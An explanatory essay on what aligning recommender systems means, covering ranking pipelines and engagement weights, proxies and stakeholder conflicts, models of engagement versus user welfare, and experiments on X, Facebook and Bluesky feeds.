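# Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani on what it means to align recommender systems

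## The authors, their essays and how a platform ranks a feed

A recommender system is an algorithm that picks which few items from a large set to show a user. Recommenders order the Facebook feed, fill the YouTube homepage and choose the articles in Google News. Nobody could sort through a day's output of posts, videos and articles unaided, so some filter is necessary. But critics have blamed Facebook's algorithms for radicalizing users, TikTok's for showing teenagers videos about eating disorders and Twitter's for political bias, as Thorburn, Bengani and Stray recount in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022).

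Aligning a recommender means matching what it optimizes for to the goals or values of the people it serves or affects. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) identify those people as users, system designers and society as a whole. This definition is hard to apply because the three groups want different things, and none of what they want comes as a number that software can maximize.

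### The series and the status of the essay

Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani have written together about aligning recommender systems since 2022. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022), published that August, sets out what platforms could disclose. At the time, Thorburn was a doctoral researcher at King's College London, Stray was a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Bengani was a senior research fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. On his student page, STAI CDT's *Luke Thorburn*, Thorburn describes his doctoral research on aligning content moderation and recommenders with the interests of society. It draws partly on computational social choice, which studies ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision. He has consulted for the British regulator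 Ofcom and advised Meta, according to KGI's *Luke Thorburn*, a biography from an institute at Georgetown University.

The three authors have a joint blog called Understanding Recommenders. In January 2023 Thorburn told STAI CDT (2023), the doctoral training centre where he was a student, that they had started it for people working in policy or civil society who may have no technical background. They wanted the articles to explain how recommenders affect society, keep the technical nuance and stay useful as references for some years. He reported positive feedback from regulators, researchers and employees of large platforms.

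Their essay on preferences came out on 11 March 2022. According to CHAI's notice *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), they argue that watching people's choices cannot reveal what they want or what is best for them. An essay on engagement followed on 27 April. According to CHAI's *What’s Right and What’s Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022), they define engagement, explore why platforms optimize for it despite known harms, and explain why the practice will probably last.

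"What does it mean to align recommender systems?" is attributed to all three authors, but a search for the exact title turns up no page or citation. The closest match is a 2021 paper that Stray wrote with other colleagues. When Thorburn listed the themes of the series for STAI CDT, he named how recommenders work, preferences, engagement, amplification, measurement, transparency and influence, but not alignment. The essay may postdate January 2023 or may have appeared under another title. Nothing below draws on its text. The arguments come from the authors' articles on other sites, their scholarly papers and their critics' work, and each is credited to the work it comes from.

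### From every post to a slate

Judging what a recommender optimizes for requires knowing which part of the system does the optimizing. Because platforms keep their algorithms proprietary, Thorburn and colleagues pieced together the common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalistic investigations and leaked documents. They acknowledge that each source has limitations, but they found the same pattern across them. A recommender is a pipeline that starts with every available item and discards most of them in stages.

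The first stage is moderation, which the authors use to mean the automated filters that remove items from consideration, though the word usually also covers policy-making, human reviewers and appeals. Some filters exist because a country's laws make companies liable, for instance for defamation or copyright infringement. Others enforce the platform's own rules on matters such as nudity or public health misinformation. A filter may remove an item or only flag it so that a later stage can rank it lower. Platforms typically remove the same items for all users at this stage, while all later stages depend on the user and the context.

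Candidate generation then cuts the pool, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. On feeds made up mostly of accounts the user follows, as the Twitter timeline and the Facebook News Feed were in 2022, the candidates are the posts those accounts have made since the user's last login, plus high-ranking posts from earlier sessions that the user has not yet seen. On platforms without following, such as Netflix and Google News, and in places such as the YouTube homepage, the platform typically runs a smaller, less accurate version of its ranking model that needs less computation. Engineers may train this small model to imitate the large one. The ranking objective therefore also affects candidate generation, and the large model never scores items that the small model scores badly.

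In the ranking stage, the system scores each candidate and sorts them from highest to lowest. Because it scores every item separately, the top of the list can be monotonous. If one political story causes outrage, and so a lot of engagement, all the top items may be about that story. A re-ranking stage corrects for this by considering the items together. Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many of any *m* items can closely resemble one another. Users sometimes need similar items, as during a breaking news event or after requesting one musical genre, so the right amount of variety depends on the setting. The top items after re-ranking form the slate that the user sees, often with advertisements that a separate recommender has chosen.

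### The value model

In the ranking stage, a formula gives each item a number. Thorburn and colleagues call this formula the value model, a name some platforms also use. It is supposed to capture the value of showing this item to this user now, including value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society. It mostly contains engagement, which is user behaviour that a platform can measure. Engagement can be explicit, such as likes, comments and shares, or implicit, such as clicks on links and "dwell time", the time a user spends looking at an item.

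For every pair of user and item, machine learning models estimate the probability of each kind of engagement. Engineers train these models on past behaviour, and their only objective is accurate prediction. The value model multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

This is what people mean when they say that a platform is "optimizing for engagement". The authors add that no real platform does so exclusively. The formula also has terms for what they call integrity signals, such as the probability that an item is low-quality news or comes from an ad farm:

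score = Σ wᵢ × Pr(engagement of type i) + Σ vⱼ × (integrity signal j)

Here each v is a further weight, negative where the platform wants to hold an item back.

X, formerly Twitter, now publishes the weights it uses to rank posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the values that a Business Insider reporter found in the code that August: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. Suppose X predicts that a reader has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photo, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. For a provocative political post, the chances are 5%, 6% and 0.2%. On these three terms alone, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. The political post scores 0.025 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.365 and ranks higher, although the reader is four times as likely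 to like the photo. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 and nothing else changed, the photo would rank higher, by 0.13 to 0.125.

Negative weights can have just as large an effect. X's weight for a report is −234, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code on the developer blog JOPR. Under the original weights, a 0.1% chance that the reader will report the political post takes 0.234 off its score and drops it below the photo. JOPR points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for a particular viewer, not counts of what other users have already done, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also compensate for how rare an action is, since a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to affect the score much. A weight is therefore an imprecise measure of how much a platform values something.

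Thorburn and colleagues give examples of how platforms set their weights. YouTube favours watch time, while TikTok favours time in the app and retention (whether users come back). Instagram gives a negative weight to clicks on "See Fewer Posts Like This" because they signal disapproval. Facebook personalizes the weights to each user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to find the weights that do best on one overriding metric, such as retention, that is not in the formula. Weights also change over time. If designers enlarge the like button, people will press it more readily, so each like will mean less and the old weight will be wrong.

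### How the 2022 account has aged

The authors had to infer this formula from scattered evidence. A year later Twitter released its own, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called it the first engagement formula that a major social media platform had published. It had the predicted form, a weighted sum of probabilities.

X's current system still uses a weighted sum. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X (2026) gives the final score as the sum of weight times probability over a list of predicted actions. These include likes, replies and dwell time, as well as blocks, mutes and reports, which carry negative weights. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" because a model derived from its chatbot Grok now learns relevance from each user's history. This changes how the system makes its predictions,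 but the weights that combine them are still constants in a configuration file, as JOPR found in the August code, where the number of predictions had grown to about sixty.

The same code contains a re-ranking stage much like the one in the 2022 description. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. Another step penalizes posts that are too similar to each other. Some moderation happens after ranking, so the system selects 50 posts to show 35, because visibility checks will remove some of them. Thorburn and colleagues had noted that platforms may remove items at several points in the pipeline.

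Meta discloses less, but what it discloses is consistent with this description. In June 2026 Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* described a retrieval stage that fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, a light model that reduces them to 100, and a larger model that orders those by how likely the user is to engage with them. The company lists dozens of predictions, including whether a user will save a post, follow its author, watch more than 95% of a video or click "Not Interested". It doesn't give their weights, so an outsider cannot work out which of two posts would rank higher. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* describes a counterpart to the integrity terms, stating that the company removes or demotes content it predicts to be objectionable.

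The 2022 formula gives little room to predicted survey answers. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) acknowledges that no single prediction perfectly gauges a post's value to the user, and says the company combines predictions of behaviour with predictions from surveys. A predicted survey answer can enter the weighted sum like any other term, but it estimates what a user would say about a post rather than what they would do with it.

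The most outdated part of the essays is their description of the follow-based feed. X now draws candidate posts both from accounts the user follows and from the whole platform, and ranks them together. Facebook's feed combines the output of two systems, one for friends, Pages and groups and one for recommendations from elsewhere. Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, that LinkedIn uses a language model to turn text into numerical representations, which help it find relevant posts by people the user does not follow. When candidates can come from anyone, the feed depends less on whom the user follows and more on the value model.

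The weights have also kept changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, tracked the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click. By his reading, it went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December in four steps, and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. One user's thread is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the 2022 article would lead readers to expect frequent adjustment.

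Published code also has limits as evidence. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, questioned whether releasing part of the code would bring clarity, since the role of the Grok model in choosing posts was unclear. The May 2026 documentation makes clear that the model predicts engagement. But X supplied only a miniature trained model with it, so outsiders can check how the predictions are combined more easily than they can check the predictions themselves.

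Recommender systems that borrow the design of large language models bring a deeper change. These generative recommenders produce identifiers of items to show, much as a chatbot produces words. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has used one, OneRec, to replace the whole sequence of retrieval and ranking with a single model, at 10.6% of the running cost according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). The staged pipeline no longer describes systems like this, but they remain the exception. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that in most deployments the generative model only retrieves candidates for a conventional ranker. The ranker in *TGR* (2026), another production system, has the new architecture but still outputs a score for each item, while a separate model in the same project is meant to eliminate the stages.

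Even a single model needs an objective. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) surveys how engineers provide one. After initial training on sequences of items, they adjust the model further so that its recommendations earn a higher reward. The first OneRec took its reward from a model of user preferences, and its successor took it directly from users' feedback. Such a system may have no weighted sum to inspect when it fills a feed, but its designers already decided which user responses count, and how much, when they defined the reward.

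## Values, specification, proxies and stakeholders in a recommender

Whether a platform writes down weights or defines a reward, its designers have to tell the system what to pursue. AI alignment researchers study that task in general, and Jonathan Stray has applied their ideas to recommenders in two papers. He wrote *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) with four co-authors, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) with Halevy and a much larger group that included employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. Neither Thorburn nor Bengani co-wrote either paper, though the 2022 paper cites Thorburn on how hard it is to determine what someone prefers.

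In the 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues start from the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system act on the values of its principal, the party it acts for. They use the name "recommender alignment problem" for the task of aligning a recommender with all of the several parties it acts for at once. Carvalho (2022) has since adopted the name in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*.

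Values are what a recommender system ought to serve. A specification is a value written in a form that software can optimize, usually with a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that replaces one that is hard to measure. Stakeholders are the people whose values compete.

### Values

The 2022 paper defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The definition comes from value-sensitive design, a field that studies how to build technology around what people care about. By this definition, something counts as a value whether or not people are right to consider it important, so two conflicting values can both count.

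The 2024 journal version lists 32 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety and societal values. For most of them, Stray and colleagues suggest a way to measure the value and a design that might promote it.

| Value | Possible measure | Possible design |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | Settings that change what the system recommends |
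| Knowledge | Quizzes about the news | Lists of trending topics |
| Accuracy | How common misinformation is among recommended items | Prompts to consider accuracy before sharing |
| Mental health | A standard well-being questionnaire | "Take a break" notifications |
| Tradition and history | Percentage of locally produced content | Promotion of cultural events |

Some of these measures are closer than others to the values they are meant to measure. For example, a platform could raise its percentage of local content by showing more local advertising, without supporting local heritage.

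Stray and colleagues merged four earlier compilations, including a large BBC study of users, and discussed the result with about 40 people from organizations in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. According to the journal version, of the 29 participants who stated their sector, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all the participants were based in the US. The researchers had expected this and added ideas from feminist ethics and African philosophy. The result is a useful inventory of concerns, but it doesn't rank them for a platform, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

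Thorburn, Stray and Bengani discuss values, even though the public complaint is about harms, because a recommender has to put something first. A rule against false news removes some articles but does not determine which of the true ones a reader should see.

Agreeing on abstract values doesn't help much either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues this about AI in general. People want conflicting things, so they have hardly any specific preferences in common. They may all value justice and welfare, but these are too broad to give a system an objective.

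### Specification

Clickbait was one of the first such concerns that platforms had to turn into software. Early recommenders often ranked items by the probability of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing headlines whether or not the article was any good. According to Stray and colleagues, Facebook first tried simple measures of behaviour. In 2014 it began to consider how long people stayed on a page before coming back, and how clicks on a post compared with shares. By 2016 it was using a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, trained on examples of clickbait that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues report that learned classifiers work better than hand-designed metrics alone, and they credit the larger amount of human feedback and the more flexible model.

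Thorburn, Stray and Bengani find the same three steps in other cases. Designers identify a concept, such as clickbait, behind a bad outcome. They then operationalize it by settling on a concrete procedure for finding instances, and adjust the system so that users see more or less of it.

Engineers can make this adjustment in several places. They can add the concept to the model's objective during training. They can treat the amount of clickbait in the feed as a key metric and favour product changes that lower it. Or they can apply the classifier when the system fills a feed, to remove items or change their rank. In a value model, the classifier's output is one of the integrity signals.

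Other values fit this scheme less easily. The 2022 paper describes a hypothetical news service that wants more political diversity. The service might ask human raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and train a model to predict their answers. But the model has to consider the articles together, as in re-ranking, which takes more computation than scoring them one at a time. The wording of the raters' question also determines what "diversity" means on that service, so changing the question would change the feed.

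An invented example shows how one new term can change a ranking. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, and a comment or a share a weight of 5. Post A is an argument about parking, and post B is a guide to repairing a bicycle. For one user, the models predict:

| | Like | Comment | Share | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.60 |
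| Post B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40 |

Post A ranks first because of its comments. The platform then decides that users should find its posts worthwhile. It asks a sample of users whether posts were worthwhile, trains a model to predict their answers, and adds the predicted probability of a "yes" to each post's score with a weight of 1. If that probability is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, A's score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and B's from 0.40 to 1.00, so B now ranks above A.

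The result depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the two posts tie with scores of 0.70 each. At 0.4, the parking argument would still come first, even though the platform could truthfully announce that its ranking considers what users find worthwhile.

### Proxies

None of the terms in that formula is what the platform wants. Early recommenders tried to get closer to it by asking users for ratings. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the Usenet discussion forum in the 1990s, invited readers to rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, getting people to rate everything they read or watched proved difficult. Platforms can collect huge quantities of data on clicks and viewing time without asking users for anything.

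A proxy may follow its goal closely until somebody starts optimizing it. The 2022 paper compares this to school tests. Once scores decide which pupils advance, teachers teach to the test, and a high score no longer means what it did. People often call this Goodhart's law. On a platform, creators adapt in the same way. In the invented example, suppose the creator of post A discovers that users give better survey answers to posts that end with "everyone needs to know this". If that line raises the predicted "yes" from 0.2 to 0.5, post A scores 1.10 and overtakes the bicycle guide, although it is no more useful than before.

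The gap can appear even when nobody games the system. Predictions contain errors, and a ranker that picks the highest scores from hundreds of candidates will favour items whose scores are too high. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, a system that treats viewing time as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

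Changing the proxy may only replace one problem with another. According to the 2021 paper, a switch from clicks to time in the app could reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. Platforms have since turned to longer-term measures, but *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) reports that these still mostly amount to retention or sustained engagement. Retention figures don't distinguish users who cannot stop opening an app from users who are glad to have it.

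The weakness of predicted survey answers, as in the "worthwhile" term, is that the prediction only represents an answer, which in turn only represents the value. The 2022 paper describes using such predictions as an emerging method for aligning recommenders and advises platforms to keep checking them against real responses. These checks show whether the model predicts answers accurately, but they don't reveal a flawed survey, for instance one in which people give the answer that makes them look good.

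### Stakeholders

In value-sensitive design, a stakeholder is anyone a design choice affects. For a recommender, that includes users, creators, the platform and people who have never opened the app. In an example from the 2021 paper, driving directions can send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood. The residents have no way to give the recommender feedback about this.

These groups' interests also conflict in the invented ranking. Putting the bicycle guide first serves the user, at least by the user's own predicted judgement, but the author of the parking post loses the top position. The platform can expect a quarter as many comments from the top post, since the probability of a comment falls from 0.08 to 0.02. If the parking argument is souring relations on a street, the formula doesn't account for the effect on the neighbours.

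Spotify has had to deal openly with such a conflict. Its recommender must satisfy both listeners and artists, because either group can leave, but without intervention such systems tend to direct most of the attention to a few stars. Stray and colleagues recount that the company defined a playlist as "fair" if it contains artists at different levels of popularity. This specification is workable, but Spotify chose it, and a little-known musician might have asked for a different one.

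Sometimes the conflict is within one person. If a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people, would it be acceptable, or even obligatory, to override the user's expressed wish to watch them? The 2022 authors raise this question but leave it open.

Social choice theory formalizes such conflicts by assigning each stakeholder a utility function, which scores every possible outcome by how much that person prefers it. A social welfare function then combines everyone's scores into one, and the recommender should pick the policy with the highest expected combined score. Stray and colleagues see two obstacles. First, people's preferences are hard to find out, since a person may be uninformed, addicted or resigned to having little. Second, somebody must decide beforehand which outcomes to compare, whose preferences count and which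 rights no majority can override, so designers still have to make moral choices.

In practice, product teams usually make those choices. If a change increases diversity but lowers engagement, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. The 2021 paper objects that problems get attention when designers notice them, which favours problems that affect designers and their social circles.

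Their counterexample is a food delivery service run by volunteers. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to match donations using a Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns more points the higher it is ranked. The researchers who built the system reported that it distributed food better and that participants thought it was fairer than before. The case is encouraging, but participants in a local charity share a purpose and can sit down together, which is impossible for a recommender's billions of users.

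The question of how to set priorities remains unanswered. In the journal version, Stray and colleagues assume that a company has already chosen which value to promote, and describe only what it can do next. They call the choice a major open problem. Two years later, *Fair Agents* (2026), on personalization with several AI agents, still describes translating stakeholder values into objectives as a central challenge.

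### How far the analogy with AI alignment goes

Vendrov and Nixon, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had made a bolder claim in May 2019. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* urged effective altruists, who try to direct their efforts where they do the most good, to work on recommenders, mainly because this would help to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Both problems require systems that withstand manipulation, learn from limited human feedback and understand goals expressed in ordinary language. Recommenders already have billions of users and determined adversaries, so researchers could test ideas quickly and at full scale.

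They guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of the AGI problem, though Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything. They also listed ways the work could backfire: a system that can reduce anger could also be used to increase it, and success with recommenders might give people false confidence in more capable AI.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, found the essay's evidence that recommenders cause harm very thin. In October 2021, Thorburn, Stray and Bengani conceded this in an added note but maintained that their main argument did not depend on it. Shah also objected to the main argument. He wrote that AI alignment is distinctive because the system acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations. Recommenders don't, so he expected work on them to bring few benefits to AI alignment, and thought that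 people who care about AI alignment should work on it directly.

In the discussion under Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one of them called this the real crux, and replied that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. These recommenders can produce complex new sequences of actions towards an objective, the reply said. Shah asked how the author knew this. He thought most reinforcement learning systems just repeat what has worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

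The 2022 paper mostly supports Shah on the systems of its time. Stray and colleagues call most deployed recommenders "myopic" because these systems predict a user's response to the next slate and rank by that. Reinforcement learning could plan over weeks, but users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change, and few methods plan that far ahead. Engineers now train some generative recommenders on rewards, which moves the technology towards the authors' description, although a reward for the next few items still doesn't require long-term planning. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (2026) presents recommenders made of agents that reason and revise their own strategies as the next frontier, so these are more a research goal than the systems that fill feeds today.

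But the analogy doesn't rest on planning alone. Shah himself imagined a platform that collects thousands of users' considered judgements, trains a reward model on them and optimizes for it. The model might give something terrible a high score because its training data contained nothing similar, or optimizing for its scores might ruin the service for people whose views the sample missed. These are failures of specification and of proxies, and they can occur even when a system isn't deliberately working against its designers. Recommenders are a good place to study such failures, though a poor one for studying deliberate opposition.

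A Netflix engineer who read the essay asked, more basically, how anyone would measure whether a recommender is aligned. The engineer argued that Netflix's recommender already met a low standard, since people surely prefer its suggestions to random ones. Netflix also depends on subscriptions, which should give it a reason to offer what people will pay for. Another reader proposed a slightly higher standard, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. This reader had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended.

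Vendrov and Nixon gave their fullest answer in the 2021 paper with Stray and other colleagues. The group accepts that no single definition of value suits every recommender. They propose borrowing from the measures of well-being that governments use, which combine how people say they feel, what they say they have done, and statistics such as the unemployment rate. They also suggest showing users a summary of their past month on the platform, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well that month matched their goals.

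This gives the engineer several instruments instead of one, and Thorburn, Stray and Bengani leave open which suits which kind of recommender. The engineer had also described a case in which the instruments would give conflicting results. Viewers say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, the change could look like an improvement in a survey but a failure in the subscription figures.

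## Why engagement alone is a poor objective

Platforms have good reasons to rank by what people do, even when people say they want something else. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Behaviour also often matches what people care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared the values that American users of X said they held with the values expressed in posts they reposted. The correlation was 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Most social media revenue comes from advertising, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), so platforms also need people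 to stay and look at ads.

Thorburn, Stray and Bengani acknowledge that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that engagement still dominates ranking decisions. To that extent, platforms rely on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want.

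### A model of users who watch more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan illustrate the problem with this assumption using the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

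Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while "system 2" thinks ahead. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and takes system 1's weakness into account. Four quantities determine what happens:

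- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, which the authors call "moreishness".

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that it has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook system 1. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. Therefore:

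benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Greater moreishness makes sessions longer but the user worse off. Suppose that v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that system 2 wants five items:

| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 10 |
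| 0.5 | 6 items | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

If a platform adjusted *p* to lengthen sessions, they would grow steadily until they averaged 15 items, at which point the user would gain nothing from them. Any further increase would make the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

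Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If the platform finds content that raises *q* to 0.9 while *p* stays at zero, sessions average ten items and the benefit doubles to 20. If sessions average ten items because the content is more moreish, the benefit falls to 5. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these cases apart.

Thorburn, Stray and Bengani assume throughout that the platform wants only to make its users happy. The platform still fails, because it infers their happiness from their behaviour. A well-meaning outsider who re-ranked the feed using the same data would fail too.

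Their main theorem applies to any set of content a platform might choose from. If the most engaging content is not the best for the user, then it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds system 2's interest for longer with items of lower value. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If value in the example rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + *p*, session length and the user's benefit rise together until *p* is about 0.55, where the benefit peaks at 11.5. Sessions then keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.94, but the benefit falls to zero by that point.

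Engagement is a good guide throughout if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. If *p* never exceeds α and value always stays within β of a typical level v₀, maximizing engagement reduces the user's benefit by at most 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α), where T is the average session length under the best available content. With α and β at 0.1, v₀ at 3 and T at 5, the loss is at most about 1.3, compared with a benefit of roughly 10.

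The model is deliberately simple and assumes that items are independent of one another and that the mix of items doesn't change as the user scrolls. It proves that engagement can mislead a platform, but can't show how often this happens on YouTube or X. It also treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a philosophical choice.

### Whether users can steer the algorithm themselves

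Users might correct the platform's mistake by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would require. The user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm learns from the user's choices while maximizing engagement.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose autoplay runs for ten songs once the listener accepts a song by the singer, compared with four for calm music. The algorithm will recommend the singer unless the listener refuses those songs more than 60% of the time, because accepting 40% of them leads to as many plays as calm music (0.4 × 10 = 4). Each time the listener refuses, they give up music they would have somewhat enjoyed.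 Other users who do want the singer make it harder for the algorithm to recognize that this listener wants calm music.

Refusing therefore means giving something up now for a later benefit, and it works only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective. The horizon can be long, but a platform can shorten it considerably by offering a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "I don't want this".

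### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preference diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed (the chronological feed). Participants rated all the tweets in shuffled order, and their ratings included whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. The table shows the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological feed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

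| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. But the political tweets it chose were angrier, and people wanted them less. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform compared with a chronological feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

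The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. People had asked for less abuse of their own group, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues caution that about half of the original tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

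Epstein and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In late 2024 they studied the feeds of 715 X users and found that posts from followed accounts tended to match a user's stated values, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' stated values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values well, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin, since they made up only 6.8% of engagement and the researchers had 961 engagement events to analyse.

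### Experiments on live feeds

Ratings of individual posts can't show whether a feed changes people over weeks. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election tested this by replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The switch changed what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, may have found out why. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people already using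 it had no comparable effect. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and people whose algorithm was switched off kept following such accounts. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss effects it has already had. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds beforehand, and Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out that unmeasured differences between them explain part of the asymmetry. They found no effect on well-being or on affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters).

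Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers built three feeds and assigned each of 2,000 Bluesky users to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other side, but what they posted, liked or shared did not change significantly. After the election, people whose feed limited the influence of extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed.

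Stray and Thorburn both worked on a longer test that covered three platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months. They divided 9,386 people between five alternative rankings and a control group. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people who saw them reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

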